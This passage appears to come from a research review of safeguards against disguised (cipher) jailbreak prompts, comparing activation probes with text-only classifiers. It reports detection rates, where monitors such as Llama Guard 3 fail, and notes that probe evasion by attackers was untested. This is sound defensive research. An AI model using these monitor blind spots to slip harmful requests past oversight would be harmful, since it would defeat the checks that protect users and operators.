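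*TrajGuard* (2026) also reports good results from a detector that reads the target's activations while the target writes its reply. The detector stopped an average of 95% of attacks across four models. Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, did badly on disguised prompts. With one of the targets, it let through 20% of attacks on average and 69% of the most successful kind.

Combining a separate model with a probe on the target can still help. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the errors of the probe and the retrained Haiku were more independent than those of two retrained models, and averaging the probe's and Haiku's scores caught more attacks than either one alone. Their final system uses a probe on the target for all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic.

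Attackers who know about a probe may be able to work around it, and neither cipher study tested this. The larger obstacle for outsiders is that they need access to the target's activations. The company that runs the target has that access, so it could also avoid the proxy's blind spot by training a probe on the small model and applying it to the target's activations. It is encouraging that the 1B Llama probe worked far better on the 70B model's activations than on the 1B model's. But that test used multiple-choice questions, and He and colleagues moved their probes only between versions of the same model. None of these studies tested whether a probe from a small model detects harm in text that only a much larger target can read.
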